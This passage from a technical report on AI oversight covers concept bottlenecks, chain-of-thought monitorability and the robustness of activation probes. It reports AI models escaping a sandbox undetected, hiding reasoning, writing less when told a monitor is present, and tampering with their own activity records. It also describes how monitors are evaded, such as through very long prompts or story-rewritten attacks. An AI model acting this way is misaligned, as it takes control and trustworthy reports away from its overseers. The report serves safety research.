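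Output monitors need no access to the model's internals, but the best signal of failure depends on the model's design. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) compared three designs over 450 episodes. Sudden jerks were among the best warnings in models that choose from a fixed set of actions, while a loss of steady momentum mattered more in models that produce continuous movements. Checking the robot's speed, a common safeguard, predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

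To test the interface directly, researchers could train the same probe at every backbone layer and compare the results throughout each task, including while the robot grasps an object. The best layer may depend on which danger is being monitored. The patching results suggest reading the interface to learn whether the arm is about to reach towards someone's hand, and the early noun token to learn whether the instruction asks for a knife.

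The redesigned MolmoBot would be a good model for this test because all the information from the images and words must pass through three connections to reach the action expert. But the monitor would have to read 928 tokens at each connection, and it would miss the information about the robot's own position, which goes directly to the action expert.

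## Can overseers rely on human-readable bottlenecks?

At most sites, an overseer needs a probe or some other tool to learn what an activation represents. An overseer can do without one when reading the short list of named concepts that a concept bottleneck model computes before making a decision, or the working that a reasoning model writes in ordinary language before answering. The overseer can also edit either by typing in something else. But in both cases, information that the names or words do not mention can also reach the output.

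### From an image to named concepts to a decision

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept values, and a task predictor f turns those values into a decision:

concept values = g(x)

decision = f(concept values)

The developer trains both parts on examples labeled with the concepts and the right decision. For photographs of birds, the concepts might be features such as a red wing or a hooked beak, and the decision is the species.

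Suppose a kitchen robot uses such a model to decide when to stop its arm. The two concepts are "knife-shaped object" (k) and "hand within reach" (h), each with a value between 0 and 1. The arm stops if this score is positive:

score = 10k + 4h − 12

In one camera image, a steel knife lies beside a hand partly covered by a towel. The encoder gives k = 0.9 and h = 0.2, so the score is 9 + 0.8 − 12 = −2.2 and the arm keeps moving. An overseer who notices the hand sets h to 1. The score rises to 9 + 4 − 12 = 1, and the arm stops.

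Unlike steering, this edit doesn't require searching for a direction, layer or strength. The overseer can also work out the edit's effect in advance, because the task predictor is so simple. An outsider can check the concept values against the picture without access to the encoder's weights.

### What a concept value can carry besides the concept

Suppose the labels count plastic toy knives as knife-shaped objects, and no concept describes the material. The encoder gives k = 0.9 for steel knives and k = 0.6 for toys. Both values are correctly above 0.5, but the task predictor can use the difference between them. For a toy beside a hand, the score is 6 + 4 − 12 = −2, so the arm rightly keeps moving.

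The value of k therefore carries information about the material, even though the material isn't part of k's name. This is leakage, which *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines as information in the concept values, about the task or other concepts, that goes beyond what the true concepts contain.

Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful. If the overseer changes k for the toy from 0.6 to its true label of 1, the score becomes 10 + 4 − 12 = 2 and the arm stops unnecessarily.

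A simple measure of leakage compares the model with the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

Suppose that 50 of 100 scenes contain both a knife-shaped object and a hand within reach. The object is a steel knife in 30 of these and a toy in 20. The arm should keep moving in the other 50 scenes. A predictor that knows only the true concepts must make the same choice in all 50 scenes that have both concepts, and it does best by stopping. It is right in 30 + 50 = 80 scenes. If the model is right in 95, its leakage is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

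A positive value is good evidence of leakage if the estimate of the best accuracy is sound. A poorly trained comparison predictor would make the leakage look larger than it is. A value of zero is much less informative, because a model that gets 78 scenes right scores zero but may still be using leaked information and losing the benefit through other mistakes.

In 2025, Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores that measure leakage in terms of information instead of accuracy. One measures the extra information that concept values carry about the decision, and the other measures the extra information they carry about each other. Both scores strongly predicted how models behaved when someone corrected their concepts. A developer can therefore use them to compare designs, but they don't show whether a particular correction is safe.

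### Soft and hard bottlenecks

A soft bottleneck passes the concept values on as they are, while a hard bottleneck first rounds each one to 0 or 1. In the example, rounding gives k = 1 for both kinds of knife, so the task predictor can no longer tell them apart. If the encoder gets every concept right, a hard bottleneck can't exceed 80% accuracy here.

A hard bottleneck can still leak information through wrong values. The encoder could learn to output "no knife-shaped object" for toys, and the task predictor would then let the arm move. An overseer can spot that mistake by looking at the picture, but the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 in a soft bottleneck is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary uncertainty.

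Even a soft layer is a strict bottleneck if all information must pass through the concept values, but those values can still carry information beyond the named concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this problem to the training objective, which rewards each number z for predicting its concept c but does not penalise z for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a single z could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

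Ordinary training increases I(Z; C), the information z carries about its concept, but does not limit I(Z; X | C), the information z carries about the input beyond that concept.

This also makes edits ambiguous. Many models compute the concept's probability as 1/(1 + e^−z) and pass z to the task predictor. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite z, so developers usually set z to its 95th percentile in the data to mark a concept as present, and to its 5th percentile to mark it as absent. In the example, z is about 2.2 for a steel knife and about 0.4 for a toy, so no single value of z means only that the object is knife-shaped.

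Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega add a training objective that penalises information beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls z towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. Under their assumptions, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the target. The squared distance is (3 − 2.2)² = 0.64 for the steel knife and (3 − 0.4)² = 6.76 for the toy, so training pushes the two values together. The encoder also adds random noise to z, which helps hide any small remaining difference. To mark the concept as present, an overseer then sets z to 3, a value the task predictor was trained on.

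The fix discards useful information when the list of concepts is incomplete. Once training has removed the difference between steel and plastic, the task predictor has to treat them alike, as with a hard bottleneck. Some designs accept more leakage to avoid this loss. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept with a whole vector, which Almudévar and colleagues note tends to amplify leakage.

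### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a decision depends on. Removing all leakage therefore makes decisions worse, and an overseer gains little from a model that is readable but often wrong. The important thing for oversight is that corrections help, which leakage need not prevent if the extra information is in the right place.

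Verghese and colleagues state the two conditions for such benign leakage for a model with an extra, unnamed channel Z alongside its concept values:

sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Cᵢ | other C) ≈ I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, other Ĉ)

Here Y is the right decision, X the input, C the true concepts and Ĉ the model's concept values. Sufficiency requires the extra channel to contain everything the input reveals about the decision beyond what the true concepts reveal. Localisation requires each concept's contribution to stay in that concept's value instead of spreading into the extra channel.

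To see the appeal, give the kitchen robot an extra number r, which is 1 for plastic and 0 for steel:

score = 10k + 4h − 6r − 12

For a toy beside a hand, with k = 0.6, the score is 6 + 4 − 6 − 12 = −8. Correcting k to 1 raises it to −4, so the arm keeps moving. For a steel knife, the score is 1 before the correction and 2 after it, so the arm stops either way. The model can now be right in all 100 scenes, and accurate corrections no longer cause needless stops for toys.

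Developers can encourage this arrangement by adding a term, L_int, to the training loss. L_int is the model's average loss when every concept value is set to its true label. Espinosa Zarlenga showed that, under idealised conditions, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Training with the term also improved the model's decisions after concept values were corrected.

The defence is stronger for editing than for reading. An overseer who sees k = 1 and h = 1 in two scenes can't tell from the concepts why the arm stopped in only one, because the reason is in r, which has no human-readable label. A separate channel is still better than leakage hidden inside k, since the overseer can at least vary r and measure how much the decision depends on it.

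### Accurate corrections that make decisions worse

Verghese and colleagues, whose team includes Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. For any error rate p below one half, they construct a case in which a concept value is wrong with probability p, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 1%, this shortfall is about 0.08 bits. But correcting the concept raises the average squared error by at least n × p, where n can be any positive number, so the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the conditions hold almost perfectly.

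The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. The harm is also unlimited only because the error has no upper limit, whereas a decision between stopping and moving can at worst go from right to wrong.

A task predictor learns what each combination of concept values and extra information usually means, including combinations that contain the encoder's usual mistakes. If an overseer corrects one value and leaves the rest unchanged, the new combination may have been rare in the predictor's training data.

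Correcting one mistake can also expose another that had cancelled it out. For example, when a wooden spoon lies beside a partly covered hand, the encoder in the original kitchen robot (the one without r) might mistake the spoon for a knife and miss the hand.

| Correction | k | h | Score | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | −2.2 | Keeps moving (right) |
| Hand only | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Stops (wrong) |
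| Hand and spoon | 0 | 1 | −8 | Keeps moving (right) |

Overseers will usually correct only some of the concepts, since a model may have hundreds. Verghese and colleagues therefore measure the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections

The researchers first tested models with an extra channel on simulated data. Each model had five named concepts, but the right answer also depended on 2 to 15 unlabeled concepts. They evaluated all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders in which an overseer could correct them. Without special training, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Training with L_int made correcting all five concepts helpful on average, but some partial corrections still caused harm.

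The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available, trained models on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. L_int lowered the average harm after all 50 corrections from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction helped slightly. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises even slightly above its starting value at any point, and the largest rise averaged only 0.0054. The loss can also rise without changing the model's choice of species. But these losses are averaged over many pictures, which can hide serious harm in a few. The corrections were also always accurate, whereas a human overseer would sometimes enter a wrong value.

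Verghese and colleagues reduced the harm by adding a second term to the training, L_mono. It takes a set of concepts that already have their true values, corrects one more, and penalises the model if the loss rises:

penalty = max(loss after one more correction − loss before it, 0)

In the spoon example, this would penalise the jump in loss when the overseer corrects only the hand. With both terms, the average largest rise on the bird photographs fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and the share of orders with a harmful state fell from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

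The training that made the concepts safer to edit also made them slightly less accurate to read. The mean squared error of the concept values was 0.1410 without either term, 0.1558 with L_int and 0.1461 with both.

In both experiments, full correction did more harm when the named concepts left out more of what the decision depended on. A hard bottleneck is therefore a good choice when the concepts cover nearly everything relevant and outsiders need to check the reasons for a decision. If the concepts leave out much of what is relevant, an extra channel trained with both terms makes better use of the input, but the concept values then explain only part of each decision. With either design, an overseer should correct related concepts together and then recheck the decision.

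### When written reasoning is part of the computation

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. An explanation that the model writes after its answer, or a summary that a second model prepares for the user, cannot have influenced that answer. Either may be accurate and worth reading, but editing it does not change the answer.

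Long reasoning has to pass through the text at some points, because a standard transformer can send its last layer's result back to the first layer only as a written token. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a calculation takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the previous step and needs its own layer. The model has to run at least four times to finish the calculation, with at least three written tokens linking the runs.

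Passing a model's computation through text does not guarantee that people will understand the text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,257 can carry up to 15.6 bits, and the architecture does not require the model to use those bits as a human reader would. Attention can also pass some results to later positions that never appear in the text.

Some designs further reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Looping 32 layers four times gives 128 sequential steps, enough for the whole calculation in the example. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, and argues that changes like this can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down.

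### What editing the reasoning can show

An overseer can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning. Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 6 + 9 and writes "17 × 6 = 102". The overseer replaces 102 with 112, recomputes the activations for the changed tokens and lets the model continue. If it answers 121, the answer depended on the written number.

If the model answers 111, the result is ambiguous. The model may have noticed the mistake and repeated the multiplication, or it may have retrieved the original product from its activations at the equals sign, where its layers had worked out which number to write next. The overseer changed the text but not those activations.

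Deleting all of a model's written reasoning tests whether the model needs it, which is a different question from whether the model uses it. Suppose editing a number in the reasoning changes the answer in 70 of 100 problems. In a separate test, the model solves 95 of the problems with written reasoning and 40 without it. The edits show that the model often uses the text when it is there, but the deletion test shows that it could have solved at least some of those problems without the text. If a model can do without its written reasoning, the reasoning is a less dependable place to look for signs of danger.

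Neither test reveals reasons that the text omits. If a hint in the prompt influenced the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, changing the reasoning won't reveal the hint's influence. The overseer has to remove the hint from the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

### Can monitors still learn enough from the text?

OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitors that read the reasoning can detect misbehaviour far better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs. A related OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures this with the product

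monitorability = share of misbehaviour caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it could be fragile. Later results support the warning. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

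*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines four influences on monitorability: pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models generated. It measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

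Models that predicted text better after pretraining (those with lower perplexity) also reasoned better without writing anything down. Some changes to the architecture also improved this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

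The first result is more troubling for overseers because better text prediction is a central aim of pretraining. A developer could in principle change how it uses reinforcement learning, but is unlikely to stop improving pretraining. draganover also collects evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with unwritten reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish how the two relate in their models.

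Both stand-ins, which the study itself calls imperfect, measure what a model can do rather than what it normally does. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and a model that can leave something out may have no tendency to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured similar properties while testing models before release. It published the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In the technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the main figures.

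In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The test covered only mathematics, so it does not measure how elaborate a harmful plan the model could form without writing it down.

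In a second test, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had found that leading models had little control over this. The recent models AISI tested were better at it than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test does not measure how often they would do this unprompted.

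In a third test, models tried to escape a sandbox, a simulated environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts, and the newest model in the test, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32%.

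The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, 64% of the total. Undetected escapes therefore occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45), which is the better guide to how often the model succeeded under these conditions. The 45% is the better guide to what it could do once it tried. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

This result is about monitoring actions, so it isn't evidence against reading the reasoning. If anything, it makes a second source of evidence more valuable. It also means an overseer can't assume that the record of actions will reveal whatever the reasoning leaves out.

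Models may also write differently when they suspect someone is watching. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Readable reasoning in an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

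Monitorability may not have to decline with every new model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, in the mutual-information sense of reducing uncertainty about what the model will produce. The method needs no labels for good or bad behaviour. It also avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to satisfy the monitor instead of writing informative reasoning.

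Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, and this training improved monitorability in all three. In models without such damage, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. It also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

The objective trains the reasoning to predict the output, but it does not require the output to depend only on the reasoning. Concept bottleneck models have a similar gap, because ordinary concept training makes a value predict its concept without excluding other information. Under this objective, an accurate commentary could score well even if it had no influence on the answer. A developer who uses the method should therefore repeat the editing tests after training.

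Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI has reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with their own activity records and weaken monitoring, but that their reasoning stayed transparent when they did. A monitor that reads such text can catch misbehaviour that the altered records might have hidden. When the text looks innocent, its value as evidence depends on how much reasoning the model could have done without writing it down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. For shorter tasks, an overseer also needs to watch the model's actions and activations, and should measure how much each new model can reason without writing before deciding how far to trust an innocent-looking transcript.

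## Which sites keep working when inputs or models change?

No site has proved robust to every change a deployed system goes through. A middle layer of Gemini still contained the evidence a monitor needed when prompts grew to nearly a million tokens, and small numerical changes hardly affected probes. Harmful images and reworded prompts caused much larger failures. Often the site still works, and the failure comes from how the monitor combines activations or from its training examples. A developer can fix either without looking for a new site.

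### Longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes read the same layer, in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nearly all were trained only on short prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. They also built harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

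A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of the long attacks. Suppose the ten tokens of a request score 20 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.1, which raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no request.

An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but a long enough input still dilutes them because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose each harmful token counts 3,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Ten harmful tokens then receive 97% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in one of 900,000. This probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks. The paper describes it as raising too many false alarms on long inputs, but in the results it raised almost none.

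The researchers' first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with the highest score from each of several heads (separately learned ways of scoring a token), so adding harmless text can never lower the total. But each extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. One version of MultiMax flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

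The design they selected takes averages within short windows and then picks the highest:

window score = (sum of α·v over 10 neighbouring tokens) / (sum of α over the same tokens)

final score = highest window score in the prompt

Here v is a token's score and α is its attention weight. Text outside the window cannot dilute the score, and averaging within it usually reduces the effect of a stray token, as in Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

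| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
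| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |

The layer therefore still contained evidence of the attack in long prompts, but the simpler probes failed to use it. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The researchers then ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax on its own. The final design missed 4.76% of the long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.72%.

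The new rule did not solve the problem for other kinds of change. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 13.51% and 20.65%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer, so it is unclear whether such probes would have caught more of these attacks.

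### From text to images

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and process them alongside text. Their language component has usually learned to refuse harmful text, but the same layers may not respond to harm in an image. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined this in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. At each layer, they measured how similar the last token's activations were between two harmless requests, and between a harmless and a harmful request. With text alone, a gap between these two similarities appeared at about layer 9 and was clearest near layer 20. When the harm was in the image, there was no clear gap in layers 9 to 20.

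A probe might still decode the harm there, because the similarity measure combines thousands of numbers and can miss a difference along a single direction. The missing gap fits the model's behaviour, since the model refused only about 25% of the harmful image requests.

Editing the conditioning input restored the gap. One edit inserted 300 trained vectors between the image tokens and the text tokens, and the other added a fixed, trained change to every image. With either edit, harmful images began to stand out in roughly the same layers. Refusals of harmful image requests rose to 81.89% with the vectors and 84.23% with the changed images. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.25% to 0.50% with the vectors and to 7.75% with the changed images. Both edits also worked on kinds of harmful image absent from their training.

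Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for individual neurons that cause refusals in ten vision-language models. They used probes to find neurons that were more active when a model refused a harmful request than when it answered a safe one. They then set each candidate's activation to its average on safe requests and kept the neurons for which this made refusal less likely. Because other neurons can compensate for disabled ones (self-repair), they disabled the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice.

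The search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model for harmful text, but at most 9 for harmful images. Replacing the text neurons lowered refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and by about 20 points when the question was neutral and only the image was harmful. Harmful images therefore engage part of the text mechanism in most of these models. But in some models, the edit mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and left more of the decision to refuse intact.

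The image neurons were much less robust. Replacing them lowered refusals by 2.8 to 40 points on images like those used to find them. On a separate set of images, it changed refusals by less than 4 points in seven of the eight models that had any such neurons. The search tested neurons one at a time, so it could have missed a mechanism spread over many of them.

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that text and images need separate treatment in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*. They searched separately in text tokens and image tokens for directions along which MLP outputs vary much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, and removed these directions while the model ran. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL fell to a set of jailbreaks that combine images and text, and to attacks that add small, optimised changes to an image.

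| Directions removed | Jailbreak benchmark | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00% | 61.11% |
| Text only | 10.71% | 46.13% |
| Image only | 14.30% | 15.51% |
| Both | 6.55% | 4.60% |

The choice of layer mattered less. Skipping layers 12 to 14 of this model had made attacks succeed most often, which suggested that those layers help it refuse. Editing the middle layers did work best, with an average attack success rate of 11.5%, but editing early layers gave 12.1% and late ones 13.8%. In LLaVA-OneVision, the rates were 21.7% for middle layers, 26.8% for early ones and 23.8% for late ones. A developer who extends a text-based edit to images should therefore collect harmful images to derive the edit from before refining the choice of layer.

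### Probes that use only half of the request

The danger of a request can depend on the image and the words together. Asking how to serve the food in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh and dangerous if it is spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* that a probe can score well on a test of such cases without combining the image and the words.

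They examined five public benchmarks and found that the image alone revealed much of the answer in each. They then paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, so that the image could not indicate which request was harmful. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.9390 with the photographs and 0.9645 with a plain grey picture in their place, so it could distinguish the requests by their wording alone.

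To rule out both shortcuts, the researchers built groups of four cases, like the two kinds of food combined with the two requests. Only one case in each group is dangerous, and a probe that uses only the image or only the words can rank that case first at most half the time. A probe at layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the dangerous case first in 95.8% of groups, and one at layer 7 of the smaller SmolVLM2 did so in 93.0%. At the last layer, the figures fell to 83.1% and 55.6% respectively, so an intermediate layer was the better place to read in both models.

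These probes read the last token of the prompt. In both models the image tokens come before the text and cannot take in information from it, so a monitor that reads only the image tokens will miss the user's request.

High accuracy still does not show that the model itself combines the image and the request. When the researchers ran the model on the image and the request separately and gave a probe both activations, the probe ranked the dangerous case first in 93.0% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2. Unlike the XOR example, this task suits a linear probe, because if spoiled food adds 1 to the score and a request to serve it adds 1, only the dangerous case scores 2.

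Probes on the public benchmarks also depended heavily on familiar images. In one benchmark, the usual data split left 58.5% of cases sharing an image with a case in another part of the split. With that overlap, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of hazards at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught 29.9% when all the test images were new.

Probes trained on one of two benchmarks and tested on the other had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes tested on the benchmark they were trained on. With the old threshold, the transferred probes' false-alarm rates reached 79.5%. A new threshold brought the rates back to about 5%, but the probes then caught at most 14.4% of hazards on average, because they no longer ranked dangerous cases above harmless ones. A developer whose probes fail this way needs new training examples as well as a new threshold.

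### Steering on unfamiliar prompts

A steering vector comes from one set of prompts but has to work on others. Function vectors are an extreme case. Researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain ten examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then add the result to the model's internal state as it processes a prompt with no examples, which should make the model perform the task.

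In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks in a wide range of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With default settings, only 20% of model-task combinations reached at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five examples in the prompt. Searching for the best layer, strength and number of heads raised this share to 52%, which is optimistic because it counts the best result for each combination. A related method, which replaces the whole activation at one layer, succeeded in 35% of combinations. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks.

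Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, made steering vectors for six character traits, then searched for rewordings of each test question that kept its meaning but made the steered model give the wrong answer. These rewordings are worst cases, so ordinary typos and rephrasings should do less harm.

For one trait in Qwen3-14B, the probability of the intended answer fell from 0.88 to 0.23 after the rewording. Losing the effect of steering would only have lowered it to 0.81, the probability without steering, so the rewording must also have changed the model's unsteered answer or made the vector push the wrong way.

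A better measure is how often the vector pushed the answer in the intended direction. For conscientiousness in the same model, a difference-of-means vector did so on 90% of the original questions and 41% of the reworded ones. In the worst case, with another method and trait, the share fell from 74% to 10%. Steering barely changed the answers of the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, even on the original questions, so its results are weak evidence about robustness.

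Rewording the prompts used to make the vectors also made the choice of layer less accurate. For difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, the ranking method LayerNavigator had chosen layers within two of the best on three traits. With reworded prompts, its choices were 9 to 17 layers from the best on average. Those choices had moved by only 1 to 5 layers, so most of the error arose because the best layer had moved. When steering works poorly at every layer, though, chance can easily decide which one comes out best.

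Vectors made from the reworded prompts partly restored steering on reworded questions, mainly in the medium and large models. They usually did little harm on the original questions. Developers can therefore improve an edit by including difficult wordings when they make the vector, but they should then choose the layer again by testing the model's answers.

### Fine-tuned and updated models

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and other updates change a model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations. In the worked example at the start of this report, harmful requests score 18 on average and harmless ones 5, and the threshold is 11.5. Suppose an update lowers the first number in every activation by 3. All scores fall by 9, so the averages become 9 and −4 and the probe misses the typical harmful request. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 fixes this. But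 if the update moves the information that separates harmful from harmless requests into a number that the probe doesn't use, the developer has to train a new probe.

Most of the evidence on updates is indirect. Carmichael found that one Pythia model lost readable warning signs of its errors during training, even as its predictions improved. Da Silva and colleagues compared base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. Function vectors worked better on average in the later versions, especially when the vectors included more attention heads, while the method that replaces whole activations worked worse. The researchers made new vectors for each model, so the results show that the best settings can change, but not whether an old vector would still work after an update.

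Edits to a separate component may be easier to transfer to a new system if it is similar enough to the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited the text encoder of an image generator. The edited encoder worked well in a closely related generator, but most attacks succeeded in a less closely related one.

After each update, a developer should rerun the monitor on a fixed set of labelled cases to check that the scores still rank the cases correctly and that the threshold still works. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to keep the behaviour without the signs the monitor detects.

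### Batch size and numerical precision

The company running a model can change its activations without changing the weights or the prompt. For example, the batch size, which is the number of requests a processor handles together, can change the order in which numbers are added. Order matters because computers round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The number format determines how coarse the rounding is.

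Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to detect spam or classify the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri then changed the batch size, the number format or both. At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. With float32, the most precise of the three formats, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 classifications.

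Readings taken while the model was writing were less stable because the text itself changed between runs. In the coarser bfloat16 format, a different batch size changed the first token (a word or word piece) in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens in 25%. No text diverged in float32. The probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed, but in only 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched.

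A monitor that reads only the text would have the same problem. If the monitor evaluates the model's answer, a changed verdict may be right, since one version of the answer may be more dangerous than the other. In this study, though, the probes evaluated the original message, which had not changed. To reproduce a verdict on a model's answer, an auditor therefore needs the exact text the model wrote, and should rerun the model on that text instead of generating a new answer.

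Many of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 4% of the verdicts changed. Comparing accuracy alone understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. The changes mostly affected cases very close to the threshold, and the probes' AUROC hardly changed.

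One format, float16, failed completely because some of Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can represent. All the activations recorded at the three later layers and the output scores became invalid. The study used short texts and simple properties, so developers should repeat the comparison for subtler dangers and for the compressed, lower-precision weights that many services use.

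### Do causal sites give steadier predictions?

There is good reason to expect this. If the later layers in the worked example respond only to the second number, then on unfamiliar inputs the first number, which is easier to read, could stop correlating with harm while the second still determines the answer.

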